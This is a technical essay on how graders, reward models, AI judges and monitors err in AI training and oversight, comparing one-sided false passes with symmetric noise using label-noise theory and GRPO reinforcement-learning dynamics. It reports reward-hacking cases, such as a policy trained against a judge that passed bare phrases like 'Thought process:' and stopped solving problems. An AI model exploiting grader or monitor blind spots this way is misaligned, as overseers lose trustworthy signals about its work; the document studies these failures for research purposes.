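# One-sided grader errors and symmetric noise in AI oversight

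## How graders err, and the argument about direction

Developers train and supervise AI systems with graders. A grader is anything that scores or approves a system's output: a test suite that runs code the model wrote, a program that checks answers against a key, a reward model (a neural network fitted to human ratings), a second language model acting as judge, or a person. In training, the grader's verdicts serve as rewards, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. After deployment, a grader becomes an overseer when its verdict determines what happens next, such as whether a command runs or code ships.

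All of these graders sometimes pass bad work and fail good work. One claim about AI oversight is that errors in one direction, especially passing bad work and missing violations, do more damage than random errors spread evenly over both directions.

Test suites can err in both directions at once. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks drawn from real software projects, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests failed correct programs because they required implementation details that the task description never mentioned, while others passed incomplete programs because they barely tested the requested feature. The software environment in which tests run can also cause errors. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) re-ran patches (changes to a program)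 that the same benchmark had already accepted. On tasks chosen for the purpose, they tried a store of software packages built from the reference solution. Six of 15 accepted patches failed because they relied on package versions missing from the store, and all six passed once those packages were available.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers in ways that preserve their mathematical meaning and ran the rewrites through four answer checkers. The share accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2% across the checkers. For the default configuration of one popular library, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. For example, the checker accepted an expression but rejected the same expression followed by a full stop.

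Human graders also make mistakes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four open-source maintainers review AI-written patches alongside human patches that the projects had already merged, without telling them which were which (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the merged human patches. Some of the rejections reflect taste, and the maintainers worked without their usual automated checks, but they still rejected about a third of the work that colleagues had approved, which shows that their grading is noisy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) attributes human grading errors to inattention, a partial view of what the system did, tasks that people cannot judge well even with full information, and misleading outputs.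 Reward models inherit these errors because they learn to imitate human ratings.

### Two error rates and one index

A false pass is bad work accepted. A false fail is good work rejected. When a monitor or reviewer of a system in use makes a false pass, it is a missed violation, and a false fail there is a false alarm. Let *f* be the share of bad outputs that a grader passes, and *m* the share of good outputs that it fails. The grader's power to tell good from bad is then

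J = 1 − f − m,

which statisticians know as Youden's index. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use it to describe the graders that supply training rewards. At J = 1 the grader is perfect. At J = 0 it passes good and bad work equally often, so its verdicts carry no information. Below 0 it passes bad work more often than good, and its verdicts mislead.

Papers on training rewards and papers on AI monitors use the more familiar term "false positive" in opposite senses. For Rad and colleagues, who study rewards, a positive is a pass, so a false positive is bad work that earns a reward. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI monitors, the positive class is misbehaviour, so a false positive is a false alarm. The benchmark's "miss rate", the share of misbehaviour that a monitor fails to flag, is what f measures.

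### Direction, randomness and exploitability

Discussions of imperfect oversight often conflate the direction of an error, whether it is random or systematic, and whether the policy can learn to produce it. (The policy is the model in training, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output.) Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* distinguishes oversight that is only noisy from oversight with systematic errors, and identifies systematic errors that a model can learn to exploit as the hardest case. These labels don't specify the direction of the error.

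Random errors occur independently each time the grader judges a piece of work, with a probability that depends only on whether the work is good or bad. Symmetric noise is random error with f = m, while one-sided errors fall wholly or mostly in one direction. Systematic errors depend on some feature of the task or the output and recur whenever that feature does. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) note in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that f and m stay constant under random error as the policy changes during training, but can drift under systematic error because the policy may start to produce the feature more or less often.

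Flaky tests cause nearly random errors in both directions. In re-runs by Ding and colleagues, one patch that the benchmark had rejected passed one run but failed all the others in identical configurations. This was probably a random false pass, though they did not isolate the cause. There was a random false fail on a different task, where the reference solution, which is correct by definition, failed one of three identical runs.

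AI judges also reverse their own verdicts. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) reports that when the same judge assessed school test items again, it switched between pass and fail on 2.6% to 6.6% of them, depending on the item type. One of two opposite verdicts must be wrong, so some of those flips were false passes and others false fails. The noise is seldom uniform across questions, however. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges comparing pairs of answers reversed their verdicts on identical answers about 14% of the time on average, but the rate was 4% to 6% on the median question and around half on the worst. The errors are new on each run but more common on some questions than on others, so they fit the strict definition only roughly.

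Systematic false passes differ in what triggers them. One of Xin's four checkers accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. Its tolerance was proportional, so it treated 10,001 as equal to 10,000 because they differ by only 0.01%. The error is perfectly persistent, but the policy does not choose the size of the correct answer, and it must almost solve the problem to land one unit away. By contrast, the judge in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) often passed responses consisting only of a phrase such as "Thought process:" or "Solution". A policy in training against it stopped solving problems and produced little else, with responses shrinking to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments). This kind of error is exploitable, meaning that it is a systematic false pass whose trigger the policy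 can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. Exploitability therefore depends on the policy as well as the grader, since training cannot reinforce a phrase that the policy never writes.

The effect of systematic false fails depends on whether the policy can learn to avoid the trigger. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English, and one of their models learned to answer in Chinese. A policy can't avoid a wrong answer key this way, because the correct answer fails in any language or format. The key also passes one particular wrong answer. Wrong keys are common enough to matter. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, are wrong.

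That makes six combinations, because a random error has no trigger and so the policy can't learn to produce or avoid it. A grader's f and m are totals across whatever mix of these errors it makes, so two graders with the same f and m can affect a learning policy very differently.

### What the base rate does

The direction of grader errors can matter even when every error is random, for a reason that doesn't involve learning. Suppose that 50 of a model's 1,000 outputs are correct and 950 are wrong, as might happen early in training on a hard task, and that three graders each have J = 0.8.

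| Grader | f | m | Correct outputs passed | Wrong outputs passed | Correct share of all passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0.1 | 0.1 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Strict | 0 | 0.2 | 40 | 0 | 100% |
| Lenient | 0.2 | 0 | 50 | 190 | 21% |

The three graders score equally on the index, but they are very different for someone who keeps whatever passes, whether to publish it or to train another model on it. The strict grader rejects ten good outputs and passes no bad ones, while four fifths of what the lenient grader passes is wrong. This happens because f applies to the bad outputs and m to the good ones. Here there are nineteen bad outputs for every good one, so even a small f can let through much more bad work than good.

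This lesson depends on the proportion of outputs that are good. An overseer of a system in use usually sees the reverse case, where nearly every output is fine. If 95% of outputs are good, the same percentages apply to the rejected pile, with f and m exchanged. The share of rejected outputs that are actually bad is 32% with the symmetric grader, 100% with the lenient grader, and 21% with the strict grader. The lenient grader now looks very precise, but it misses 10 of the 50 violations in 1,000 outputs. J and overall accuracy are not enough to tell which errors will dominate, because that also depends on how common good work is and what happens to the outputs that pass and fail.

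### The case for the claim

Unlike simple selection, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a checker's pass or fail verdicts on a language model's answers to train the model. The usual algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight pass, the mean is 0.25, each pass scores about +1.7 and each fail about −0.6. The algorithm then makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. If all eight answers receive the same verdict, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

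The quality of the answers affects this calculation only through the checker. Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false passes. Rad and colleagues derive that when errors are random, the sign of J determines whether the policy improves, so all three graders in the table should improve it, even the one whose passes are mostly wrong. The argument that one-sided errors are more dangerous in training must therefore rest on something other than the base rate. That argument has five premises.

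1. Random errors average out. If an error depends only on whether the work is good, every bad output earns f on average and every good output earns 1 − m. The gap between them is J, however the total error divides between f and m. No one kind of bad output gains on the others, and more samples reduce whatever scatter remains.

2. Persistent errors do not average out. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that score essays, shows the two components side by side. Between 38% and 100% of the variation among a judge's repeat scores came from the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters a model's output. Setting it to zero removed that part. It hardly touched the judges' severity, which moved by no more than 9 points on a 1,000-point scale. Taking more scores from such a judge, in the audit's words, "sharpens a biased estimate".

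3. Training moves towards overrated outputs and away from underrated ones. Let the true reward be the score a perfect grader would give. Where the actual grader scores an output above its true reward, training makes that output more common, and the error touches a growing share of the policy's work. Where the grader scores an output too low, the output becomes rarer and the error fades with it. Anthropic compares the first case to a student whose teacher is less intelligent: the student can learn to write answers that earn high marks while knowing that they are flawed. No such insight is necessary. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which people rated a simulated robot hand from flat images. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight to an object instead of towards the object, because on a flat image the raters could not tell the difference.

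4. Graders of hard-to-check work lean towards passing. A reviewer needs to find a flaw in order to fail a piece of work, and one who finds none will usually let it through. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that research on making AI systems safe contains many tasks of this type, with no clear criteria and with human judgement that errs in consistent ways. The restriction to hard-to-check work is essential, since programs that match answers against a key mostly err by rejecting.

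5. Missed violations stay hidden, while false alarms get noticed. A false alarm interrupts somebody's work, and that person has a reason to complain. A missed violation looks exactly like a clean result. Attention makes matters worse: AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that human auditors who see a stream of almost entirely good work will find it hard to stay alert for the rare failure. If so, overseers will tend to underestimate f, and whoever maintains them will hear mostly about m and adjust accordingly.

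Premise 3 matters most, because without it the argument would show only that persistent errors persist in either direction, and would not single out false passes. The premise is also conditional, since training can move towards an overrated output only if the policy sometimes produces it. The checker that accepts off-by-one answers fully satisfies premise 2 but gives a policy very little to exploit. Premises 4 and 5 are empirical generalisations about existing graders and institutions, and measurements could support them for one kind of grader and refute them for another.

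The following sections test each premise. The oldest evidence on whether random errors average out comes from supervised learning, where researchers have long trained models on data with wrong labels.

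## Wrong labels in supervised learning

In supervised learning, a model learns from labeled examples. Reward models and many AI judges learn this way, from marks that people or an older grader gave to earlier work. Whether random errors average out therefore depends on what a classifier, a model that sorts work into good and bad, learns from partly wrong marks. Theorists have studied this since the 1980s, and the answer depends mostly on how the errors are spread over the examples.

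### Four kinds of label noise

In 1988, Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed the mildest model, uniform noise, in which each label flips independently with the same probability η < 1/2. In the terms used for graders, this is symmetric noise with f = m = η.

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the short proof that such noise preserves the order of good and bad classifiers. Suppose that a classifier is wrong on a share R of examples. It disagrees with a noisy label if the label is right and the classifier is wrong, which has probability (1 − η)R, or if the label is wrong and the classifier is right, which has probability η(1 − R). Together these make

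η + (1 − 2η)R.

A classifier with fewer true errors is therefore expected to disagree with the noisy labels less often. With enough examples, a learner that picks the classifier with the fewest disagreements will pick a good one.

Symmetric label noise increases the number of examples needed to tell classifiers apart. At a noise rate of η = 0.2, classifiers with true error rates of 5% and 10% disagree with 23% and 26% of the labels, so the five-point gap between them shrinks to three. The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so noise multiplies it by 1/(1 − 2η)². This factor is about 2.8 at a noise rate of 20%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. Caro (2020), in *Binary Classification with Classical Instances and Quantum Labels*, shows that increasing the number of examples by this factor is enough when some available classifier is perfect. For symmetric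 noise, 1 − 2η equals J, so the factor is 1/J².

Having enough data does not guarantee that a fast learning algorithm exists. Diochnos mentions parity functions, which compute whether an odd number of chosen inputs are switched on. They are easy to learn from clean labels, but researchers widely believe that uniform noise makes learning them intractable, and some cryptography relies on that assumption.

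In class-dependent noise, the general form of random error, bad and good items can have different error rates, f and m. Learning is still possible as long as J is above 0, so one of the two rates can exceed one half.

Under example-dependent noise, each item's label has its own probability of being flipped. This model suits human raters, who err more often on borderline work than on clear cases. In Massart noise, a special case, all these probabilities stay under a common bound below one half.

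Malicious noise is far more severe than uniform noise. With probability η, an adversary may replace both an example's item and its label. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that no learner can then guarantee an error below ε if η is ε/(1 + ε) or more. Two rules might agree on everything except one rare kind of item, which makes up a share ε of the examples. The adversary inserts that item with the wrong label at every opportunity. Correctly labeled copies arrive at rate (1 − η)ε and wrongly labeled ones at rate η. When these rates are equal, which happens at η = ε/(1 + ε), the data look the same whichever rule is true, so collecting more doesn't help. A learner that must get its error below 5% can tolerate less than 4.8% malicious noise, compared with almost 50% uniform noise.

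Diochnos shows that an adversary who can change only labels, and only at randomly chosen positions, does no more harm than uniform noise. The most harmful strategy is to flip the label at every one of those positions, which is uniform noise, and any label the adversary leaves alone stays correct. The proof assumes that a perfect classifier is available. An adversary who chooses the positions can do much more harm. In one of Diochnos's examples, flipping slightly more than ε/2 of the labels forces an error of at least ε, because the adversary concentrates the flips on certain kinds of item until most of their labels are wrong.

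Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare an adversary who may corrupt a random subset of the examples with one who sees all the data and then picks the subset. For deterministic classifiers, the best achievable error at noise rate η is η/(1 − η) against the first adversary and 2η against the second. The gap can be much larger for learners that must also run fast. If the examples come from a fixed, known source, then under a standard cryptographic assumption, for any multiple, such as a hundred, there are learning problems where fast algorithms tolerate that many times as much corruption of a random subset as of a chosen one. These problems are artificial, but the placement of wrong labels matters more generally. Wrong labels scattered at random increase the amount of data a learner needs, whereas the same number concentrated on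 one kind of item can teach the classifier the wrong answer for that kind.

### How one-sided errors move the cutoff

Even scattered errors can mislead a classifier if they favour one direction. Let h be the probability that an item is good, given everything the classifier can observe about it. The item receives a "good" label if it is good and escapes a false fail, with probability (1 − m)h, or if it is bad and gets a false pass, with probability f(1 − h). The total probability of a "good" label is

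h′ = f + (1 − f − m)h = f + Jh.

A classifier that makes as few mistakes as possible on the noisy labels passes an item when h′ exceeds one half. As Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derive, that happens when

h > (½ − f)/J,

which is the same as ½ − (f − m)/(2J). With perfect labels the cutoff would be one half. The three graders below all have J = 0.6.

| Grader | f | m | Probability of a "good" label | Cutoff the classifier learns |
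|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.6h | h = 0.50 |
| Lenient | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 + 0.6h | h = 0.17 |
| Strict | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6h | h = 0.83 |

An item with h = 0.3 is probably bad. The symmetric grader labels such items "good" 38% of the time, so a classifier trained on its labels correctly learns to fail them. The lenient grader labels them "good" 58% of the time, so a classifier trained on its labels passes them all, although seven in ten are bad. More data doesn't fix this, because it only brings the learned cutoff closer to 0.17, which is too low.

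The second form of the cutoff shows that the sign of f − m determines which way the cutoff moves, which can't be determined from J alone. For a given nonzero difference, a smaller J makes the move larger. If f reaches one half while m stays at zero, the cutoff falls to zero and the classifier passes everything that has any chance of being good.

The harm this does depends on the task. If the classifier can tell almost for certain whether each item is good, then every h is close to 0 or 1, and cutoffs of 0.17, 0.5 and 0.83 all lead to the same verdicts. The cutoff matters only for items whose quality remains uncertain. A learned judge of short arithmetic answers could therefore stay accurate despite labels lenient enough to make a judge of research proposals useless.

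### Rankings and balanced error

As long as J is positive, h′ rises with h, so both sort items in the same order. A classifier trained on the lenient grader's labels would still be good at choosing the best of sixteen answers, even though its verdict on any single answer would be too generous. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on telling gamma rays from other cosmic particles, makes the same point about its own data: with class-dependent noise, the only difficulty is finding the cutoff.

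The usual measure of a ranking is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen good item ranks above a randomly chosen bad one. AUC involves no cutoff, so the shift cannot affect which ranking is best.

Unlike the previous measure, balanced error involves a cutoff, but class-dependent noise still leaves the best classifier unchanged. Balanced error is the average of a classifier's false-pass and false-fail rates, or (1 − J)/2 if J describes the classifier. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) call both measures "corruption-immune" in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. To minimise balanced error, a classifier should pass an item when h is above p, the overall share of good items. Noise turns h into f + Jh, where J now describes the labels, and turns the share of items labelled "good" into f + Jp. Because the same formula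 applies to h and the cutoff, an item that was above the cutoff stays above it, and the learner doesn't need to know f or m.

This immunity is useful only when the goal is low balanced error. If 95% of all work is good, the classifier that minimizes balanced error rejects an item that has a 90% chance of being good. That may suit a monitor looking for rare violations, but it would not suit homework grading.

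The measured values also change, even though the best classifier does not. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, give the exact relation. Let a be the share of truly good items among those labelled "good", and b the share of truly good items among those labelled "bad". Then

noisy balanced error = (a − b) × true balanced error + (1 − a + b)/2.

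With the lenient grader and equal numbers of good and bad items, a is 0.71 and b is 0. A perfect classifier would then appear to have a balanced error of 14%. Developers who compare classifiers on the same noisy labels will still rank them correctly but will misjudge how good the best one is.

### Losses that tolerate noise

Everything so far assumes a learner that directly minimises the number of mistakes. Real training methods minimise a loss, a penalty that varies smoothly with the classifier's output and so allows gradual improvement. Even uniform noise may not average out, depending on which loss is used.

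*An Average Classification Algorithm* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) describes a cautionary example from Philip Long and Rocco Servedio, in which a straight line can perfectly separate three points in a plane. If every label has the same nonzero chance of being flipped, however small, a linear classifier trained with any of a broad family of convex losses, including the logistic loss, does no better than random guessing on the clean data. These losses penalise a confident mistake without limit, so a few flipped labels on points far from the line can shift the line out of place.

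Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, prove that a simple condition prevents this. A loss is symmetric if the penalties that an output would receive under the two possible labels always add up to the same constant K. If the penalty under the true label is L, the expected penalty under uniform noise is

(1 − η)L + η(K − L) = (1 − 2η)L + ηK.

This has the same form as the formula for counting mistakes, so the classifiers stay in the same order. The sigmoid and ramp losses, which level off for large mistakes, meet the condition, but the standard convex losses do not.

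Charoenphakdee and colleagues extend the result to AUC and balanced error under class-dependent noise. With a symmetric loss, noise only rescales the quantity being minimised and adds a constant. With other losses, it adds terms that vary with the classifier, so training can produce a different classifier. In their experiments, symmetric losses did significantly better than many common alternatives on corrupted labels. However, a symmetric loss that is never negative cannot be convex, which makes it harder to minimise. Also, a developer who needs h to send uncertain cases to a human cannot recover it from the resulting classifier.

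Van Rooyen and colleagues point out that a sufficiently flexible classifier also avoids the failure in the three-point example, because it is not restricted to a single straight line. Whether random errors average out therefore depends on both the grader and the training method.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the developer knows f and m, any bounded loss can be repaired. Write G for the penalty that the classifier's output would receive if the item's label were "good", and B for the penalty if it were "bad". Natarajan and colleagues replace the ordinary penalties as follows:

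- for an item labelled "good", [(1 − f)G − mB]/J
- for an item labelled "bad", [(1 − m)B − fG]/J

Averaged over the random flips, the new penalty equals the one the true label would have given. With the lenient grader, a "good" label keeps its ordinary penalty G, while the penalty for a "bad" label changes from B to 1.67B − 0.67G. A truly bad item gets a "good" label four times in ten and a "bad" label six times in ten, so its average penalty is 0.4G + 0.6(1.67B − 0.67G). The G terms cancel, leaving B.

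Dividing by J can make individual penalties much larger, and it multiplies the part of the error bound that comes from limited data by up to 2/J. That part usually shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving J requires about four times as much data, as with uniform noise. Researchers have since applied the same kind of correction to rewards in reinforcement learning.

A simpler fix keeps the same loss but weights mistakes differently for each label. Passing items whose h exceeds 0.5 is equivalent to passing those whose h′ exceeds (1 + f − m)/2, which is 0.7 for the lenient grader and 0.3 for the strict one. For the lenient grader, the developer can achieve this by giving mistakes on "good" labels a weight of 3 and mistakes on "bad" labels a weight of 7. The relative weight depends only on f − m, and Natarajan and colleagues tune it as a single number by cross-validation.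 On a synthetic dataset whose classes overlapped, their methods achieved over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

Estimating the rates is the hard part. Under uniform noise, a perfect classifier, if one is available, disagrees with a share η of the labels, so η equals the lowest achievable disagreement. Under class-dependent noise, if some items are certain to be good and others certain to be bad, the highest h′ in the data is 1 − m and the lowest is f. Without such items, the labels alone cannot determine the rates. If 70% of a group of similar items carry a "good" label, an accurate grader may have judged a group that is 70% good, or a lenient grader with f = 0.4 may have judged one that is 50% good.

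### When one label can be trusted

One-sided noise has the advantage over symmetric noise that one of the two labels stays reliable. If f = 0, every item labelled "good" is good, and only the "bad" labels are uncertain. Natarajan and colleagues treat learning from positive and unlabelled examples as a case of one-sided noise. The learner has some confirmed good items and a mixed set that nobody has checked, and it treats every unchecked item as if it were labelled "bad".

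The formula for h′ reduces to (1 − m)h, which leaves one unknown rate instead of two. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) points out that the learner can use the overall share of good items in place of the noise rate. If half of all items are good but only 30% are labeled "good", then 0.3 = (1 − m) × 0.5, so m = 0.4. When a lenient grader never fails good work, the "bad" labels are the reliable ones, and methods that train only on verified failures rely on this.

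How much a trustworthy label helps depends on which class is rare. The factor a − b in the formula for balanced error measures how much of a true difference between two classifiers remains when they are scored on noisy labels. Its values for the three graders with J = 0.6 are as follows.

| Share of items that are good | Symmetric | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
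| 5% | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.98 |

With equal numbers of good and bad items, both one-sided graders preserve more of the difference than the symmetric one. If only 5% of items are good, the strict grader preserves nearly all of the difference, while the lenient grader does worse than the symmetric one because its false passes outnumber the few good items labeled "good". At 95% good, the lenient and strict graders' results swap. So one-sided random noise can be easier to learn from than symmetric noise, provided the trustworthy label marks the rarer class.

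### Noise that depends on the example

Real graders find some items harder than others. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) let f and m vary by item. The formula for h′ still holds for each item, but its consequences for a whole dataset change.

Suppose first that each item's f and m are equal and below one half, though some items are much noisier than others. Then h′ always falls on the same side of one half as h, so the best classifier on the noisy labels is also the best on the true ones. If a classifier is only close to the best, its excess error on the true labels is at most 1/(1 − 2η) times its excess error on the noisy labels, where η is the highest flip rate of any item. This guarantee assumes that the learner can represent the best classifier.

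Symmetric noise can change the ranking of items when its rate varies across them, although it leaves the cutoff at one half. An item with h = 0.9 and a flip rate of 0.4 has h′ = 0.58, while an item with h = 0.7 and no noise keeps h′ = 0.7. Both correctly pass, but the first now ranks below the second. One-sided noise at a constant rate moves the cutoff but preserves the ranking. Balanced error is also no longer robust to symmetric noise when the rate varies, because its cutoff is usually not one half.

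Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking survives under stricter conditions. The error rates must depend only on a score that ranks items in the same order as h, and they must be highest for borderline items. The difference m − f must also not increase as h rises, which rules out a grader that becomes relatively harsher towards better work. Human raters who err mainly on close calls might meet these conditions, but a judge that favours long answers would not, because its error rates depend on length, which is a poor guide to quality.

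They also ran a small experiment a decade ago, using simple linear models on handwritten digits. They flipped labels most often near the boundary between two digits, then tested the models on clean labels. With 30% of the labels flipped, ordinary ridge regression still told 6 from 7 correctly 94.5% of the time. With almost 45% flipped, its accuracy fell to 69%, compared with 81% for the Isotron, which also learns how h′ varies with the model's score. The task was easy because the experimenters had removed the ambiguous digits beforehand. Modern neural networks can also memorise individual wrong labels, a problem that these theorems about ideal classifiers do not address.

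All of these guarantees require f + m to be below 1 on every item. The judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* roughly reach that limit on their worst questions, where their verdicts are effectively random and a classifier can learn nothing from them.

Systematic false passes can do damage even where the condition holds. Suppose a certain phrase makes a grader pass bad work 90% of the time, but the grader never fails good work and is otherwise accurate. An item that contains the phrase and has probability h of being good is then labeled "good" with probability h′ = 0.9 + 0.1h. A worthless item with the phrase is labeled "good" 90% of the time, so it ranks above an item without the phrase that has an 85% chance of being good. Both the cutoff and the ranking are then wrong, and more data of the same kind only reinforces the error.

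The standard correction barely helps, because it relies on overall rates. If a tenth of bad items contain the phrase, the overall f is only 0.09, and the correction would still give a worthless item with the phrase an 89% chance of being good. To do better, the developer would have to know that the phrase matters and measure f separately for items that contain it.

In supervised learning, such a fault stays the same size because training the classifier does not change how many items contain the phrase, whereas training in reinforcement learning can change that number.

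## Random reward errors in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the policy produces the outputs that the grader marks, so the share of bad outputs changes during training. Random errors cannot steer the policy towards any particular kind of bad output, but they can slow or stop training. The size of this effect depends mainly on J, and less on whether the errors are false passes or false fails.

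### Why f drops out

If the true reward is 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one, their average rewards under random errors, 1 − m and f, fit one formula:

expected reward = f + J × true reward.

GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward. If a share p of the outputs is bad, that mean is f + J(1 − p) on average, and subtracting it leaves J × (true reward − (1 − p)). As Gupta and Joshi point out, f cancels out and J scales what remains.

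Suppose that a quarter of the outputs are good. After subtracting the mean, a perfect grader's rewards are +0.75 for a good output and −0.25 for a bad one. A lenient grader with f = 0.4 and m = 0 gives 1 for good outputs and an average of 0.4 for bad ones. The mean is 0.55, which leaves +0.45 and −0.15. A strict grader with f = 0 and m = 0.4 gives an average of 0.6 for good outputs and 0 for bad ones. The mean is 0.15, which again leaves +0.45 and −0.15. Both graders shrink the perfect grader's signal to 60% of its strength, so the direction of the errors has made no difference so far.

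### From one update to a whole training run

Rad and colleagues extend this to an equation for how p changes on a single prompt. They describe the policy by the log-odds of a bad output, a number that can take any value and that training adjusts. The equation combines three quantities:

- The average score of good outputs exceeds that of bad ones by J/s, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation s.
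- An update moves the log-odds by p(1 − p) times this gap, since the policy needs to sample both good and bad outputs to compare them.
- A small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much.

Multiplying them gives

dp/dt = −η J p²(1 − p)² / s(p),

where t is training time and η is the learning rate. If q = 1 − m − Jp is the share of outputs that pass, then s(p) = √(q(1 − q)).

Every factor on the right except J is positive when p is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines the direction of training. The share of bad outputs, p, falls towards 0 if J is positive, has no tendency to move if J is 0, and rises towards 1 if J is negative. A prompt that the policy never answers correctly stays at p = 1 whatever the grader does, because there are no correct answers to reinforce.

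Rad and colleagues summarise the case of positive J as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise slows learning but does not change the policy's end point. When J is positive, the wrong answers in their model also drift towards equal probability, which supports the premise that random errors average out.

The claim about the endpoint holds only if the reward alone drives training. Many developers add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from the starting model. Training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A smaller J weakens the effect of the reward, so the policy settles at a higher p, and longer training doesn't lower it.

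### Where direction returns

The subtraction removes f, but dividing by s makes the scores depend on f and m separately. On a hard prompt that the policy answers correctly 1% of the time, a perfect grader rarely passes an output, so s is only about 0.10 and the gap between the average scores of good and bad outputs is about 10. With a strict grader that has m = 0.1, passes are still rare and the gap is 9.5. A lenient grader with f = 0.1 passes ten wrong answers for every right one, which raises s to 0.31 and reduces the gap to 2.9, although the strict and lenient graders both have J = 0.9.

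The table gives the time a policy needs for two stretches of training, in units of 1/η. These figures come from integrating the equation numerically and don't appear in Rad and colleagues' paper. The last two columns replace s with its behaviour in groups of eight outputs.

| Grader | f | m | 1% to 10% correct, very large groups | 90% to 99%, very large groups | 1% to 10%, groups of 8 | 90% to 99%, groups of 8 |
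|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Lenient | 0.1 | 0 | 34.6 | 15.2 | 46.5 | 41.2 |
| Strict | 0 | 0.1 | 15.2 | 34.6 | 41.2 | 46.5 |
| Symmetric | 0.05 | 0.05 | 27.4 | 27.4 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

In very large groups, random false passes more than double the time a policy takes to get started on a hard task, while random false fails barely matter there. Near the end, these effects are exactly reversed, because the equation stays the same when good and bad are swapped along with f and m. A nearly perfect policy produces few failures, and false fails obscure the real ones. At equal J, symmetric noise slows the policy more overall than either one-sided error. The policy takes 67 units to climb from 1% to 99% with the symmetric grader, compared with about 62 with either one-sided grader and 39 with a perfect grader.

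Rad and colleagues describe noise as increasing the training needed by a factor of 1/J, which would be only 11% more at J = 0.9. That factor leaves out the change in s, which raises the increase to 58% for the one-sided graders.

Small groups remove most of the difference between the lenient and strict graders. In a group of eight, a lone pass scores +2.6 however rare correct answers are, so even a perfect grader cannot give a rare success the very high score that makes learning fast in a large group. At 1% accuracy, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. The first stretch of training then takes only about 13% longer with the lenient grader than with the strict one. The lenient grader also makes the updates noisier, because it passes at least one wrong answer in 57% of the groups with no correct answer. Each of those updates pushes the policy towards whichever wrong answer happened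 to pass, though the pushes cancel on average.

The effect also depends on the algorithm. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Gupta and Joshi describe, does not divide by the standard deviation, so s drops out of the equation and the average course of training depends only on J.

### Experiments that separate the two directions

Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 problems, groups of eight and no KL penalty. A test suite supplied the true verdict on each program, and they flipped verdicts independently at set rates. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. The model scored about 12.8% on 594 held-out problems before training.

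| J | f | m | Problems solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The results rank in order of J. At J = 0.3, a grader that failed 70% of good programs trained a slightly better model than one that passed 70% of bad ones. The low starting accuracy explains this gap better than the late-training result that Rad and colleagues link it to. At 12.8% accuracy, the equation predicts that the run with false fails starts about 2.3 times as fast as the other, or 1.25 times as fast once it accounts for groups of eight. In the late-training result, as p approaches zero, p shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if m = 0 and to 1/t otherwise. That favours the grader without false fails, which did worse here, and no run came close to perfection.

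This is the most direct evidence that random false passes do more harm than random false fails, but the difference is only 1.4 percentage points, measured for one model at one value of J. The equation predicts that random false fails do more harm when the policy is already good at its task, a case Rad and colleagues did not test.

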